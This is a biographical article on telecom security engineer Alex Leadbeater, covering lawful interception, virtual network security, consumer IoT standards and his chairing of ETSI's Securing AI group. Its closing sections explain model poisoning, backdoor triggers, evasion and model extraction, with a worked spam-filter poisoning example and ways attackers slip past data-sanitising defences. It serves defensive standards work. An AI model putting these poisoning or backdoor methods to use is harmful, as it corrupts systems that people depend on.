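# Alex Leadbeater: from telecom security standards to chairing ETSI's Securing AI group

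## Early career: satellites, BT, lawful interception and virtual networks

Alex Leadbeater is a British telecommunications engineer who has worked on security standards since about 2001. He chaired the Securing Artificial Intelligence group at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) from January 2020 to February 2023, and he chairs the institute's cybersecurity committee, TC CYBER. He has also led standards groups on lawful interception and the security of virtual networks. For most of this time he worked for BT, the British telecommunications company. In January 2023 he moved to the GSMA, the association that represents mobile operators worldwide, where he is Technical Security Director.

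### Standards bodies and their chairs

ETSI writes technical standards for telecommunications and information technology. It is one of three European standards organisations recognised by the European Union and has more than 900 members from over 60 countries, including companies, universities and governments (ETSI, 2026). It is also one of the regional bodies behind 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks. 3GPP dates from 1998 and has 15 working groups, according to Samsung. Leadbeater's early standards work was in SA3, the working group on security, and in its subgroup on lawful interception, SA3-LI.

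Much of his later work was in ETSI's own groups, which differ in standing. A Technical Committee (TC) is permanent and can draft formal European Standards. An Industry Specification Group (ISG) forms around a particular subject and publishes group reports and group specifications. Non-members may join an ISG, though on different conditions, according to ETSI's page on network virtualisation. An ISG's documents also bind fewer people. For example, a disclaimer in ETSI's *Network Functions Virtualisation (NFV); NFV Security; Security and Trust Guidance* (2024) limits the document to the views of the members who took part in the group.

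A chair runs the meetings, looks for consensus and represents the group to others, while other people write the documents. The minutes of an SA3-LI meeting in January 2005 show this division of labour (3GPP, 2005). The chair, Brye Bonner of Motorola, opened the meeting, reported on sister groups, set up a study group when delegates could not settle a question, and took away an agreed text to present to American experts. Berthold Wilhelm of the German regulator was rapporteur, or editor, for two of the group's three specifications, and Ron Ryan of Nortel was rapporteur for the third. Companies and government agencies submitted the changes. Chairing a group is therefore good evidence that colleagues trusted someone to run it, but weak evidence that he wrote what it published.

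### From Warwick to SA3-LI

Leadbeater took a master's degree in electronic engineering at Warwick University and began his career in satellite communications, according to ETSI's undated biography, *Alex Leadbeater*. KNect365's *Alex Leadbeater*, an undated conference biography, dates the degree to 1999 and puts the satellite work before BT. Neither biography names the satellite employer or the year he joined BT. ETSI made him a Fellow in March 2025 and said he had attended his first SA3 meeting 24 years earlier, in about 2001 (ETSI, 2025). He was attending SA3-LI for BT by November 2003, so if the 1999 date is right, he worked in satellite communications for at most four years.

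The November 2003 meeting took place in London, and 3GPP (2004) filed its report the following February. At the time of the meeting, engineers elsewhere in 3GPP were working out how a phone could reach the mobile network over a wireless LAN, through an encrypted tunnel to a gateway. The tunnel could hide the traffic at the point where an operator would intercept it, and the gateway might be in another country. Koen Jaspers, who attended for the Dutch justice ministry, wanted the group to state that law enforcement needed either decrypted text or the keys. Leadbeater introduced the draft reply conveying the group's concern to SA3 and the network architecture working group.

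Fourteen months later he stood for vice-chair. In a letter dated 10 January 2005, *BT Support for Alex Leadbeater as VC of 3GPP SA WG3-LI*, Dickerson (2005) pledged BT's full support and the resources he would need for the job. He was the only candidate, and 3GPP recorded that SA3-LI elected him by acclamation at its meeting in Barcelona on 18–20 January. At the same meeting he helped draft a technical reply to another working group, and the delegates sent it with his wording for one of the answers. The delegates came from operators, equipment makers, the UK Home Office, the FBI and German domestic intelligence.

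Minutes from 3GPP (2007) and 3GPP (2009) list him as vice-chairman in February 2007 and November 2009, both times under Bernhard Spalt of Siemens. In 2009 he also agreed to act as liaison officer between SA3 and the subgroup, which 3GPP minuted alongside Wilhelm's retirement. He became chairman of SA3-LI on an unknown date after November 2009 and probably before February 2013, when he filed the meeting agenda, usually the chair's task, in the document register of 3GPP. He apparently still held the post in November 2025, since SA3's minutes for that month, from 3GPP, attribute a report to "Alex (SA3-LI Chair)", without a surname.

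### How lawful interception works

In *ETSI LI Standards Overview*, slides with a 2014 copyright date, Leadbeater defined lawful interception as capturing a target's use of communications, including location, and delivering it to law enforcement, both in real time. He distinguished it from data retention, in which an operator stores customer details and usage records for a period in case the authorities ask for them.

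Interception starts when a law enforcement agency, or in some countries another authority such as a court, submits a warrant to the operator, as Rizzo (2022) explained for 3GPP in *Lawful Interception in mobile networks*. The operator's administration function then provisions the target by giving the relevant network equipment the identity to look for and the delivery equipment the details of where to send the results. From then on, a point of interception in the network detects the target's communications and copies two kinds of data. Intercept-related information is data about a communication, including failed call attempts, changes to the target's services, and location. Content is whatever the parties exchange. The two streams travel over separate internal interfaces, X2 and X3, to a mediation function, which converts them into a standard form and delivers them over two handover interfaces,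 HI2 and HI3, to the agency's monitoring facility.

In this design, the agency has no direct access to the network. The operator controls the administration and mediation functions, and anyone outside its environment must not be able to reach the X interfaces. Interception has its own security domain so that staff without interception duties cannot detect it, and the operator is responsible for audit. Leadbeater presented operator control and the restriction to named targets as safeguards for privacy and proportionality, and said they were among the reasons countries outside Europe had adopted ETSI's interception standards.

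He also listed nine current and future challenges without explanation: encryption, the mobility of services and users, correlation, volumes, privacy by design, dynamic interception, cloud computing, network virtualisation and transnational networks. The minutes of his own group, SA3-LI, include an example of the encryption problem. In February 2007 he warned the group that a draft internet standard for media security could cause problems because it encrypted traffic end to end. When only the two parties hold the keys, an operator can still copy the content, but the agency cannot read it.

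Delegates at the same New Orleans meeting spent a long time on Direct Tunnel, an option that another group had introduced for efficiency. It let a user's data bypass the node where operators had intercepted it. The architecture group suggested turning the option off for interception targets. Ericsson objected that this would alter the normal running of the network, against SA3-LI's own requirements, and that some jurisdictions might forbid it. Delegates preferred to intercept at a gateway further along, but 3GPP recorded that operators would have to filter the data there to avoid collecting more content than a warrant allowed.

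Critics object to built-in interception on privacy and security grounds. A corrupt employee, a foreign intelligence service or a government that issues warrants too freely could listen to any customer of the network if it controlled the interception function. Hiding the function from ordinary staff protects investigations but also makes abuse harder to notice. ETSI's *Lawful Interception* defends interception by saying that it helps to combat terrorism and serious crime and that the law obliges providers to supply the information.

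In his slides, Leadbeater answers the objection by pointing to the design's named targets, operator control, isolation and audit. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that an agency could take whatever traffic it wants, since the agency can get only what the operator sends. It is a weaker answer to the threat of an intruder who has taken over the operator's own administration function. The design also cannot make a warrant proportionate, because, as Rizzo noted, national law decides which parts of the standards apply. Nor does it settle the dispute over encryption, which is unchanged since 2003, when Jaspers asked for plain text or keys.

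### Virtual networks and the missing edge

The isolation that Leadbeater relied on became harder to provide when operators turned to network functions virtualisation (NFV), which runs network functions as software on general-purpose servers instead of dedicated equipment. Many functions can then share one server, which a program called a hypervisor divides into virtual machines. The hypervisor can read the memory of all of them. Faynberg, in *A Quick Introduction to the NFV SEC WG*, concluded that operators must be able to trust the hypervisor, that they need specialised hardware, and that "there is a problem with Lawful Interception". If the staff who run the servers can look inside any virtual machine, they can see the list of interception targets stored in one of them.

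Igor Faynberg of CableLabs, the cable industry's research body, chaired the security working group of ETSI's Industry Specification Group on Network Functions Virtualisation (NFV). The working group had begun in 2012 as three experts exchanging e-mails under Bob Briscoe of BT, and by Faynberg's account had grown to more than 30 active participants who met weekly for two hours. Its members elected Leadbeater vice-chair at a plenary in Bilbao on 21–24 February 2017, according to ETSI (2017). ETSI's rules require an election every two years, and *NFV#25* (2019), also from ETSI, reported that he became chair in February 2019, with formal appointment at a plenary in Beijing. The group was still working on lawful interception at the time.

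For a while he chaired four groups at once, which a KNect365 biography lists as TC CYBER, NFV security, the AI group and SA3's "regulatory" subgroup, evidently SA3-LI. The biography must date from between January 2020, when he took over the AI group, and his departure from BT three years later.

His public statements on NFV are more detailed than those on interception, and they return to the difficulty of protecting software that has no fixed boundary because management systems start, copy and move it between shared servers. In older networks, operators put hardware firewalls around and between physical machines, so the equipment behind them could survive with weak protection of its own. In the worst case, somebody could stop an attack by unplugging a cable, as Faynberg and Leadbeater (2018) pointed out in *Facing the NFV security challenge*.

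In *Whole System Security Challenges in Virtualised Networks*, a talk to a forum of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Leadbeater (2022) said that NFV "removes the edge" and that every component and protocol therefore has to be secure by default. He added that much of the security of older networks had never been written into a standard. Each operator kept it as corporate memory, and it varied from one operator to the next, so engineers had no common baseline to compare the new systems against.

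In the 2018 article, Leadbeater and Faynberg argued that virtual networks could be safer than their predecessors, because an operator can spread firewalls and monitoring through the network as software, without sending anyone to a site. They expected AI tools to watch for unusual activity, mostly flagging it for a human analyst. By 2022 he was calling NFV "fundamentally more secure" than older systems, provided operators implement all of ETSI's NFV security standards and guidance. His slides contain no measured comparison of attacks on the two kinds of network, and much of the talk covered why that condition is hard to meet.

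Some of those reasons concern facts that are readily available in a physical network. A virtual function relies on its host for the time, and an administrator can pause it or make its clock run fast or slow, which damages the logs that investigators rely on. It also cannot determine its own location, and keeping a record of that location is very difficult if the network changes hundreds of times a minute. Each function may need hundreds of digital certificates to prove identities, and the operator has to store, renew and revoke them all. In his view, containers, a lighter way to package software without a separate operating system for each function, made matters worse. They lack built-in memory isolation, and they start and stop so fast that interception from outside the function becomes "essentially impossible".

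In *Introduction to NFV SEC WG & NFV Security Challenges*, a tutorial from his time as vice-chair, Leadbeater (2018) judged that a whole network under one hypervisor and one set of administrators was likely to be insecure. As a remedy, he said that each sensitive function in critical national infrastructure needed at least two separate layers of administration, that some needed four or more, and that a breach in one layer must not affect another. He estimated that 85 per cent of 3GPP functions are sensitive, but gave no method. Even if the figure is only rough, it implies that most functions in a mobile core need special protection.

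The other half of the remedy was the hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor. As the tutorial described it, the enclave loads validated code and proves that nobody has altered it. It then loads the data and runs the code while no other process, including the hypervisor, can inspect, change or replay the work. Afterwards it passes the results only to authorised functions and destroys the data beyond recovery. For servers without enclaves, he pointed in 2022 to ETSI TS 103 457, a specification for sending the sensitive part of the work to a more trusted machine.

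Enclaves existed, but operators found them awkward to use. In Cybersecurity Magazine's undated *Interview with Alex Leadbeater, Chair of TC Cyber at ETSI*, Leadbeater said that processor makers had been selling chips with enclaves for four or five years, but the kernel of Linux, the operating system beneath most of this software, generally lacked native support for them. Engineers had to adapt the system themselves, and the next software patch could break their work. He thought the danger was not yet acute, because the "virtual" networks then in service were still racks of servers. Functions hardly moved between them, and operators could still protect them with hardware firewalls. That would not be possible with fully cloud-native networks, and he saw little rapid progress in preparing for the change.

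In the ENISA talk, Leadbeater argued that certification adds cost for little benefit if it fails to reduce the threat it was meant to address, and that overlapping requirements slow innovation. He wrote that if the end user does not receive the intended security or privacy, both the regulation and the certification have failed.

The date he gave up the NFV security chair is unknown, but Leslie Willis, also of BT, held it by 19 October 2023. Willis (2023), in *ETSI NFV & NFV Security State of the Nation*, still listed the complexity of enclaves and the lack of support "from Chip to Kernel and beyond" among the open challenges. The group was also still working on its specifications for container security and for isolation.

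## Chairing ETSI's cybersecurity committee

### What TC CYBER does

TC CYBER has the widest remit of the groups Leadbeater has chaired. Most ETSI committees write standards for one technology, such as intelligent transport or digital signatures, and handle the security of that technology themselves. TC CYBER coordinates their security work and writes standards for security needs that no other ETSI committee covers, according to ETSI's *TC CYBER Activity Report 2019* (2019). Leadbeater told Cybersecurity Magazine that the other groups also use its expertise for specific projects.

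TC CYBER produced TS 103 457, a specification for sending sensitive work to a more trusted machine, which benefited engineers working on virtual networks, among others. In a roadmap article for *Internet Security* (2019), an issue of ETSI's magazine, Leadbeater called the specification essential for securing virtual functions. The roadmap also covered digital forensics, critical infrastructure and guidance on complying with EU law.

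The committee sometimes takes over whole groups. In 2015, ETSI started an Industry Specification Group on quantum-safe cryptography, which is encryption that a quantum computer could not break. ETSI made it a working group of TC CYBER in March 2017. The group works out how to put this encryption into practice and leaves designing the algorithms to academics and other bodies.

In 2018 TC CYBER updated five technical reports based on a prioritised list of defences from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit. The 5 October announcement by CIS (2018) is the earliest firm evidence that Leadbeater was chairman.

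Leadbeater's predecessor was Charles Brookson, who started the process of creating the committee in 2014. ETSI's *Charles Brookson* says he was its first chairman for four years and vice-chairman for another two, which puts the handover in about 2018. In *Overview of Cybersecurity*, Brookson (2017) still called himself chairman in September 2017. In June 2018 he spoke for TC CYBER on a panel at ETSI's Security Week (ETSI, 2018). The day before, Leadbeater had chaired a session on major cyberattacks, and ETSI listed BT as his only affiliation. The handover therefore probably came that summer, but without an election notice the safe range is September 2017 to 5 October 2018.

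Leadbeater chaired TC CYBER and the AI, NFV security and interception groups at the same time from late January 2020, when the AI group appointed him (Nally, 2020, *ETSI appoints AI group leaders*). This overlap ended no later than 17 February 2023, when ETSI (2023) announced a new chair for the AI group. It may have ended earlier, since the date he left the NFV post is unknown. A biography that Cybersecurity Magazine (2023) attached to a podcast still listed him as working at BT and chairing all four groups, but it was already out of date.

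This combination was somewhat awkward because TC CYBER writes standards to protect private communications, while SA3-LI specifies how operators intercept them for the police. Operators such as BT have to do both, and Leadbeater's day job was to reconcile new technology with legal duties.

### The BT post

In his October 2021 slides, Leadbeater gave his title as Head of Global Obligations Futures & Standards at BT Security. ETSI says he specialises in bridging the gaps between changing communications technology and operators' regulatory duties on security, privacy and public safety.

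The slides for *RE-D, Changes Are Coming* (Leadbeater, 2021), a talk to the British trade association techUK and the UK SPF, show what this work involved. They describe a planned EU measure under the Radio Equipment Directive that would require many products with a radio to avoid harming the network, protect personal data and support features against fraud. The text was already frozen but did not define "security by design" or "state of the art". The standards bodies had only an informal agreement with the European Commission that "state of the art" meant established industry practice. The measure also required devices to log security events, but did not make clear what the manufacturer was responsible for or how data protection law applied.

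The timetable was also tight. Manufacturers would have 30 months to comply, probably starting in January 2022. The European standards they were meant to follow would take up about 20 of those months, and the EU might still reject them. Without an accepted standard, a manufacturer would need a direct evaluation by a notified body, an independent assessor.

Leadbeater also looked for conflicts between laws. A draft EU regulation on ecodesign would have let users return to earlier versions of a device's software, with no specific exception for security patches. A user could have brought back a flaw the manufacturer had already fixed. He warned that one product might need certification twice, under the Radio Equipment Directive and the EU Cybersecurity Act, or three times once the planned Cyber Resilience Act arrived.

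### Why insecure devices sell

Leadbeater set out his views on consumer devices most fully in the Cybersecurity Magazine interview. He mentions ETSI's AI security group in it, so he gave it after October 2019. He said that people generally buy a smart device for reasons other than security, even if one option carries a security mark. Manufacturers know that security adds cost and that many customers will not pay extra for it. They also lack security specialists, a shortage he put at 10 to 15 per cent in Europe. He said that software engineers with no security background design most of these products.

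He made the same argument in Electronic Specifier's *Making provisions for cyber security*, an undated interview from about 2020. He said consumers traditionally choose a cheaper product in glossy packaging over a secure one. He cited a figure from the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, that only 13 per cent of products gave users a way to report a flaw to the manufacturer. He also said that when he asked a room of device makers at an ENISA conference whether they had a scheme for disclosing vulnerabilities, or had heard of one, he got blank faces.

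Neither interview contains sales data, and Leadbeater later cited a survey that suggests the opposite of his claim. In a statement for ETSI (2024), he reported GSMA research in which 64 per cent of consumers called security "very important" in choosing a smartphone. People may not act on their survey answers when they shop. They may also care more about security on a phone that holds their photos and messages than on a cheap light switch, which makes his claim more plausible for cheap devices than for phones.

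He expected the law to change manufacturers' incentives. He gave the example of a fridge with a small Wi-Fi capability, where the Radio Equipment Directive applies to the whole fridge, not just the Wi-Fi module. If every fridge sold in the EU has to meet the same requirements, a manufacturer that spends money on security no longer loses out to one that does not. Standards let manufacturers show that they have done enough. In many countries, he said, following an industry standard provides a degree of "Safe Harbour" protection if there is a breach.

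In the interview he prematurely described these legal requirements as if they were already in place. In October 2021 the directive's security measure was still awaiting final approval, and he expected compliance to start in June 2024. He also said that the Cybersecurity Act requires certification of IT products. However, in *Achievements of Cybersecurity Standardisation & Rolling Plan*, a talk to an ENISA event, Leadbeater (2020) referred to "voluntary" certification standards (his quotation marks). He expected people to keep using many existing products for another 10 or 15 years, so even a binding law would take time to have an effect.

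### The consumer device standard

TC CYBER's main answer to the problem was EN 303 645, a European Standard for internet-connected consumer devices. A team in the committee began work in 2018 and released a first specification, TS 103 645, in February 2019. ETSI (2020) announced the full standard in June 2020. Contributors included the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the UK department for digital policy, and companies such as Bosch, Samsung and Huawei. The Finnish communications agency Traficom took part from the start, and ETSI worked with the other two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Leadbeater chaired the committee and promoted the standard in articles and interviews.

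The standard has 13 main security provisions, including a ban on universal default passwords, a way to report vulnerabilities, and software updates. In *Setting a global standard for cybersecurity in the IoT*, Leadbeater explained that the standard sets outcomes and lets manufacturers choose the method, because attackers keep changing their techniques. Even a simple provision can be hard to meet. A laptop's owner chooses a password during installation, but many small devices have hardly any user interface, so the manufacturer has to solve the password problem during design.

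The standard's 13 headings contain 68 detailed provisions, of which 33 are mandatory and 35 are recommendations. Leadbeater told Electronic Specifier that a home device needs to meet all 68 to be secure, and that one meeting only the mandatory provisions, which is enough to comply, would not be very secure. He defended the lower threshold as a first step. Some makers of cheap devices were already objecting that they could not meet all 13 headings, and asking for too much too early would have put manufacturers off. He expected the committee to raise the minimum in another two or three years.

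Traficom launched a security label for consumer devices in November 2019, using criteria based on the first specification, and the British Standards Institution based a Kitemark certification scheme on the same specification. TC CYBER began writing TS 103 701, a set of test scenarios for checking products against the standard.

### Certifying the maker or the product

Leadbeater preferred to certify manufacturers and their processes rather than products. He told Cybersecurity Magazine that if a product passed, he would say "the test wasn't good enough", and that the product would probably fail the next day because of a previously unknown threat. He therefore thought an assessor should ask how a company designs its software and whether security is part of that work from the start. A company with good habits would still make mistakes, but he was reasonably sure it would fix them quickly.

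In *Vision of the Future*, a talk to ENISA, Leadbeater (2021) also argued that certifying a company's design method improves everything it makes, while testing one product does not automatically improve the way the company designs the next. He said that open-source software, which many products share, is too large and changes too fast for formal product evaluation. He thought that in-depth security testing would "always be subjective".

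This argument is strong for flaws that nobody has found yet but weaker for known ones. A tester can check whether a baby monitor has the same default password as every other unit, and the buyer has good reason to want the answer. A certificate for the manufacturer does not show that its engineers followed the process on this model. Auditing a process also takes judgement, so it shares the subjectivity that Leadbeater complained of in testing. His confidence in quick repairs also assumes that the device can receive an update and that the manufacturer still supports it.

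TC CYBER's work on smartphones set security requirements for the product itself. In November 2021, ETSI (2021) released TS 103 732, a protection profile for phones and tablets. A protection profile lists the security requirements for a type of product, so that evaluators can assess different models in the same way. This one uses the Common Criteria, an international framework for security evaluation, and covers areas such as encryption, secure start-up and resistance to physical attack. Operating system developers, phone makers, network operators, regulators and user associations contributed to the specifications. Three months after the release, *Talking About Cybersecurity and Cell Phones* (Paultre, 2022) presented an interview with Leadbeater about the profile. By January 2024, the committee had expanded the specifications to cover biometric authentication, and France's cybersecurity agency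 had certified the profile.

Product evidence also has support in the industry. In GSMA's *Global initiative to boost consumer confidence in mobile device security*, Dave Kleidermacher of Google welcomed a scheme that would let people assess a smartphone's security before buying it.

In his 2020 talk, Leadbeater included NESAS, a GSMA and 3GPP scheme for mobile network equipment, among ETSI's certification priorities. Under NESAS, auditors examine the vendor's processes, and accredited laboratories test the equipment against requirements that 3GPP writes. Using both checks addresses most of the objections to his position, but it costs more than either check alone and may be too expensive for a cheap household device.

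### Replaceable cryptography

Leadbeater's advice on encryption also assumes that today's defences will fail. He told Cybersecurity Magazine that a system should never depend on a single cryptographic algorithm and that its operators should always be able to swap algorithms. He considered this ability, known as crypto agility, more important for the time being than having quantum-safe algorithms. It prepares a system for the failure of any algorithm, whether a quantum computer or an ordinary mathematical advance breaks it.

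Agility doesn't protect data that an attacker has already recorded, as Mark Pecen of the security company ISARA explained in the same 2019 issue of ETSI's magazine as Leadbeater's roadmap. An attacker can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when a powerful enough quantum computer exists, so medical records and other long-lived secrets need protection early. The argument is sound, although ISARA had a commercial interest in it because it sold quantum-safe products. Pecen recommended combining a key from a conventional method with one from a quantum-safe method, so that an attacker has to break both. This is compatible with Leadbeater's rule against relying on one algorithm, and TC CYBER was already working on a specification for it.

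Leadbeater was more concerned with devices that nobody can update. His example was a two-dollar sensor with a ten-year battery, buried in a road, which might be too expensive to make updatable. In some industrial settings, such as nuclear sites, operators would have no way to update a device even if it were designed to allow updates. He said old algorithms are also "ridiculously difficult" to withdraw because there is always one device left that uses them. He suggested that engineers consider using a gateway to shield weakly designed home devices from attack.

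## Chairing the Securing AI group, 2020 to 2023

ETSI launched its Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI) in October 2019. In the launch notice, ETSI (2019) said that autonomous machines might make decisions that harm the people relying on them, either by design or because of someone's malicious intent. ETSI thought that once machines made some of the decisions, security teams would have to reassess their usual cycle of identifying risks, protecting against them, detecting attacks and responding.

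The group's founding members included BT, Huawei, Telefónica, Cadzow Communications and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They scheduled the first meeting for 23 October in Sophia Antipolis, France. At its second meeting, in late January 2020, the group appointed Leadbeater, then at BT, as chair, according to ETSI (2020). Kate Reed of the NCSC became first vice-chair and Tieyan Li of Huawei second vice-chair.

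The group had three aims. The first was to protect AI systems from attacks, such as slight changes to a traffic sign that make a car's vision system misread it. The second was to counter malicious uses of AI. The group later cited a fraud in which criminals used AI software to imitate a voice and persuaded an energy company employee to transfer $240,000. The third was to use AI for defence, for example by monitoring a system for unusual behaviour.

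### The five planned reports

At the launch, ETSI planned three documents: a threat ontology to align terminology, a problem statement, and a report on the supply of training data. By January 2020 the group had added a report on mitigation and another on security testing.

It made sense to begin with definitions. Leadbeater wrote in *Vision of the Future*, his February 2021 talk to ENISA, that security standards exist to set a common minimum baseline against defined threats, and hardly anyone had defined the threats for AI. According to ETSI's launch notice, there was no common understanding of what counted as an attack on AI. ETSI had called the ontology and the problem statement "specifications", but the group published both as group reports, which describe a subject without setting requirements. The reports name no individual authors, so they are evidence of the group's views, not specifically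 Leadbeater's.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (GR SAI 004), dated December 2020, appeared first. It followed the model of an earlier problem statement from ETSI's work on network virtualisation, where Leadbeater already chaired the security group. It concentrates on machine learning and divides the life of a system into eight stages, from collecting data to updating the finished model. The group looked for threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability at each stage. It found all three kinds in training and deployment, but nothing specific to machine learning in the design and software-building stages.

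The problem statement describes four types of attack:

- **Poisoning:** the attacker corrupts the model, normally during training.
- **Evasion:** the attacker leaves the model alone and changes its input, sometimes by only a few pixels.
- **Backdoor:** the attacker plants a hidden pattern during training and later uses a matching input to trigger the behaviour they want.
- **Reverse engineering:** the attacker queries a secret model repeatedly to work out how it functions or to copy it.

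According to the launch notice, the problem statement would also rank the threats by priority and recommend actions, which would set the scope and timetable for later work. The published version has no such ranking or plan. The group acknowledged that many theoretical attacks had never happened outside research, because attackers had too little motive or reward.

The mitigation report, GR SAI 005 (ETSI, 2021), is dated March 2021 and covers deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind image and speech recognition. In its May announcement, ETSI (2021) said the report sorts defences by whether they protect a model during training or in use, and by whether they strengthen the model itself or work independently of it. ETSI also warned that existing defences could become less effective as attacks developed. Most of these defences came from academic research, and their assumptions might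 not hold in practice.

The group's third publication, in August 2021, was GR SAI 002, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security*. It follows training data from its source through storage, labelling and processing to the finished model. The group found no law, policy or standard that specifically covered the security of this chain. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation govern personal data, but they mostly address what the data contains, not whether someone has tampered with it to mislead a model. The group also noticed a possible conflict between privacy and security. If many people used a legal right to have their data erased, the erasures could undermine a model trained on that data, and an attacker might be able to exploit this.

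The threat ontology, GR SAI 001, was meant to align everyone's terms, but it came out fourth, in January 2022, so it had to take its definitions from the problem statement. An ontology here is a formal map of concepts and the relations between them. Existing lists of threats mostly record that one thing is a type of another, such as forgery being a type of manipulation. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (2022) argues that such lists cannot easily express attacks in several steps, such as intercepting data to impersonate someone. It also describes how AI changes risk, which ETSI calculates as impact multiplied by likelihood. An attacker who uses AI usually does no more damage with each successful attack, but can try many more targets, so the likelihood rises.

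The group did not finish the fifth report, on security testing, during Leadbeater's term. In early 2021 he expected a first specification on testing by the end of the second or third quarter, according to *ETSI Unveils First AI Security Standard Blueprint*. Cadzow (2024) still listed the report as a draft that February in *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)*. The successor committee published it that July as TR 104 066, four and a half years after the group announced it.

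ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) covers ways of generating test cases for machine-learning systems, judging whether a system has passed them, and deciding when to stop testing. Engineers test ordinary software by comparing its output for a given input with the correct one. This is difficult with machine learning because they often don't know every correct output in advance, and a system that keeps learning may later give a different output for the same input. The report deals only with the machine-learning component, although the rest of the product also needs testing.

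The group published work beyond the original five. *ETSI Releases ETSI GR SAI 006 for AI/ML Hardware Security* (Cox, 2022) describes an April 2022 report on the hardware that runs AI.

### How data poisoning works

Unlike a conventional program, whose rules a programmer writes, a machine-learning model derives its rules from examples. An attacker who can change the examples can therefore change the rules without altering the program.

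Suppose a spam filter learns from emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. It blocks a new email containing a word if more than half of the training emails with that word were spam. Of the 100 training emails that contain "invoice", 80 are spam, so the filter blocks new emails containing that word. An attacker who wants to send fake invoices has to bring the share of spam down to half or less.

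The group described three main ways to tamper with training data, all of which would work here. The attacker could change the labels on 40 of the spam emails to "legitimate", reducing the share of spam to 40 in 100. They could add 100 harmless emails that mention invoices, making it 80 in 200. If they had full access to the data, they could delete the word from 70 of the spam emails, leaving 10 spam emails among the 30 that still contain it. In each case the fake invoices get through even though the program works as its designers intended.

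In practice, a model may combine thousands of features, so nobody can find the problem by counting one word. Training sets are also very large and often come from several suppliers. The group cited an experiment in which researchers added malicious samples to a medical dataset used to set doses of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. Relatively few false records greatly changed the dose for more than half of the patients.

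Some attackers just want the model to fail. Researchers showed in 2008 that poisoning could make email spam filters too inaccurate to use. A backdoor makes the model fail only on certain inputs. For example, an attacker can train an image-recognition model to misclassify any picture that contains a particular symbol but handle other pictures normally. Ordinary accuracy tests are likely to miss this because the test pictures will not contain the symbol.

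By August 2021, the group had found no published case of a data supply chain attack causing substantial real-world harm. It argued that this was not evidence that no such attacks had happened, since a competent attacker would be hard to detect. This is a fair point, but without published cases the group had little basis for estimating how common the attacks were.

Each defence has gaps. A data owner can calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the data, and sign it cryptographically. If someone later alters the data, the fingerprint no longer matches. But this check cannot detect data that were already false when the owner signed the hash. Verifying the whole process amounts to training the model again, which may be too expensive except for high-risk systems.

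Developers can also remove unusual records before training, assuming that poisoned records stand out. An attacker can evade this by adding slightly odd data over a long period, which gradually changes what the system treats as normal. Another method rejects any data that noticeably reduce the model's accuracy, but a well-designed backdoor barely affects overall accuracy. Frequent retraining makes a model less dependent on any one poisoned dataset but gives attackers more opportunities to add bad data.

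The group wrote in its threat ontology that undoing the damage poisoned data do to a model usually takes substantial retraining, with plenty of reliable data and computing power. A company that adapts another organisation's model may also inherit any backdoor in it, and further training on the company's own data does not necessarily remove it.

### Leadbeater's case for AI security

Leadbeater's statements on AI from this period are fairly general. When ETSI announced the problem statement on 13 January 2021, he complained that there was a lot of discussion of AI ethics but "none on standards around securing AI" (ETSI, 2021). ETSI later claimed in its magazine that no standards organisation had addressed the subject before the group existed (ETSI, 2022).

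Both statements are slightly overstated. The group's problem statement lists a report by the US standards agency NIST on the terminology of attacks against machine learning. Its data supply chain report mentions that an international standards subcommittee published a technical report on trustworthy AI in mid-2020. Leadbeater made a more defensible claim when he told Cybersecurity Magazine that ETSI then had the only standards group specifically examining the underlying security of AI.

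In an interview for 6GWorld's *The Common Ground of AI Ethics and Security Concerns* (2021), Leadbeater said he thought AI needed separate treatment because its data sources, models, algorithms and feedback loops each add complications that security engineers do not meet in traditional IT. They therefore cannot just reuse their existing precautions. He also said that AI tends to "creep into things relatively unintended", which suggests that a company may need to secure AI it never deliberately adopted.

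The group's reports support the first part of this argument, but they also show that much of the older advice still applies. Many attackers would reach training data by stealing passwords or exploiting unpatched software, as they would any other file. The group recommended staff training, limited access rights, prompt updates and good records. These measures do not help when the attacker publishes bad data on a public website and waits for a developer to collect it. Leadbeater's claim is strongest for attacks like this, which do not require breaking into a system.

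He also told 6GWorld that a citizen should be able to understand that an AI application is unbiased, get some assurance that it is secure, and know that it is working as intended. This was much more than the group could provide at the time. Its problem statement says designers can explain the decisions of simple models, such as decision trees, fairly easily, but those of neural networks are much harder to explain. It also treats explainability as more a matter of assurance and trust than of security.

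Leadbeater told 6GWorld that the group would spend another 18 months to two years on a high-level view and then start to develop technical mitigations. On that timetable, work on mitigations would begin around the end of his term.

### Ethics, bias and the limits of security

Leadbeater regarded security as a hidden layer beneath ethics. He argued that an AI system can only be relied on to act ethically if nobody can manipulate it, so it needs "some form of assured trust underneath". He thought the public paid more attention to ethics because ethical failures are easier to understand. He gave the example of chatbots that became racist because their developers got the security or the feedback loops wrong.

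In a well-known case from 2016, a chatbot learned from its conversations on social media, and internet trolls got it to post highly offensive messages within a day. The group used this example twice, under bias in the problem statement and as a coordinated data poisoning campaign in the data supply chain report. Both descriptions are accurate, since the attackers poisoned the data and the result was a biased chatbot. The example fits Leadbeater's argument well because better control over what the chatbot learned from might have prevented the damage.

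Bias can also appear without an attacker. Kathleen Walch, an analyst at the AI research firm Cognilytica, gave 6GWorld the example of a system that approved loans at a higher rate for people born in even-numbered years. The system had learned this pattern from a coincidence in its training data. Walch said that bias is "always going to be there" and that developers have to think about how to mitigate it.

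The security checks on training data might not catch this error. The lender could have collected genuine records, stored them safely, signed them and trained the model on an unaltered copy, and the checks would correctly show that nobody had tampered with the data. To find the problem, someone would have to compare decisions across groups of applicants and ask whether the differences made sense. They might not think to compare even and odd birth years, which is why Walch called bias hard to spot.

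The group made the same distinction, writing that bias is not necessarily a security issue and may just mean that the system fails to do its job. Some work still helps with both security and bias. A developer who knows where each record came from and looks for strange patterns has a better chance of finding both poisoned data and misleading coincidences. Leadbeater's claim is sound if he meant that ethical AI requires security, since a fair system needs protection from people who want to make it unfair. But security alone is not enough, because it cannot correct a system that was already unfair.

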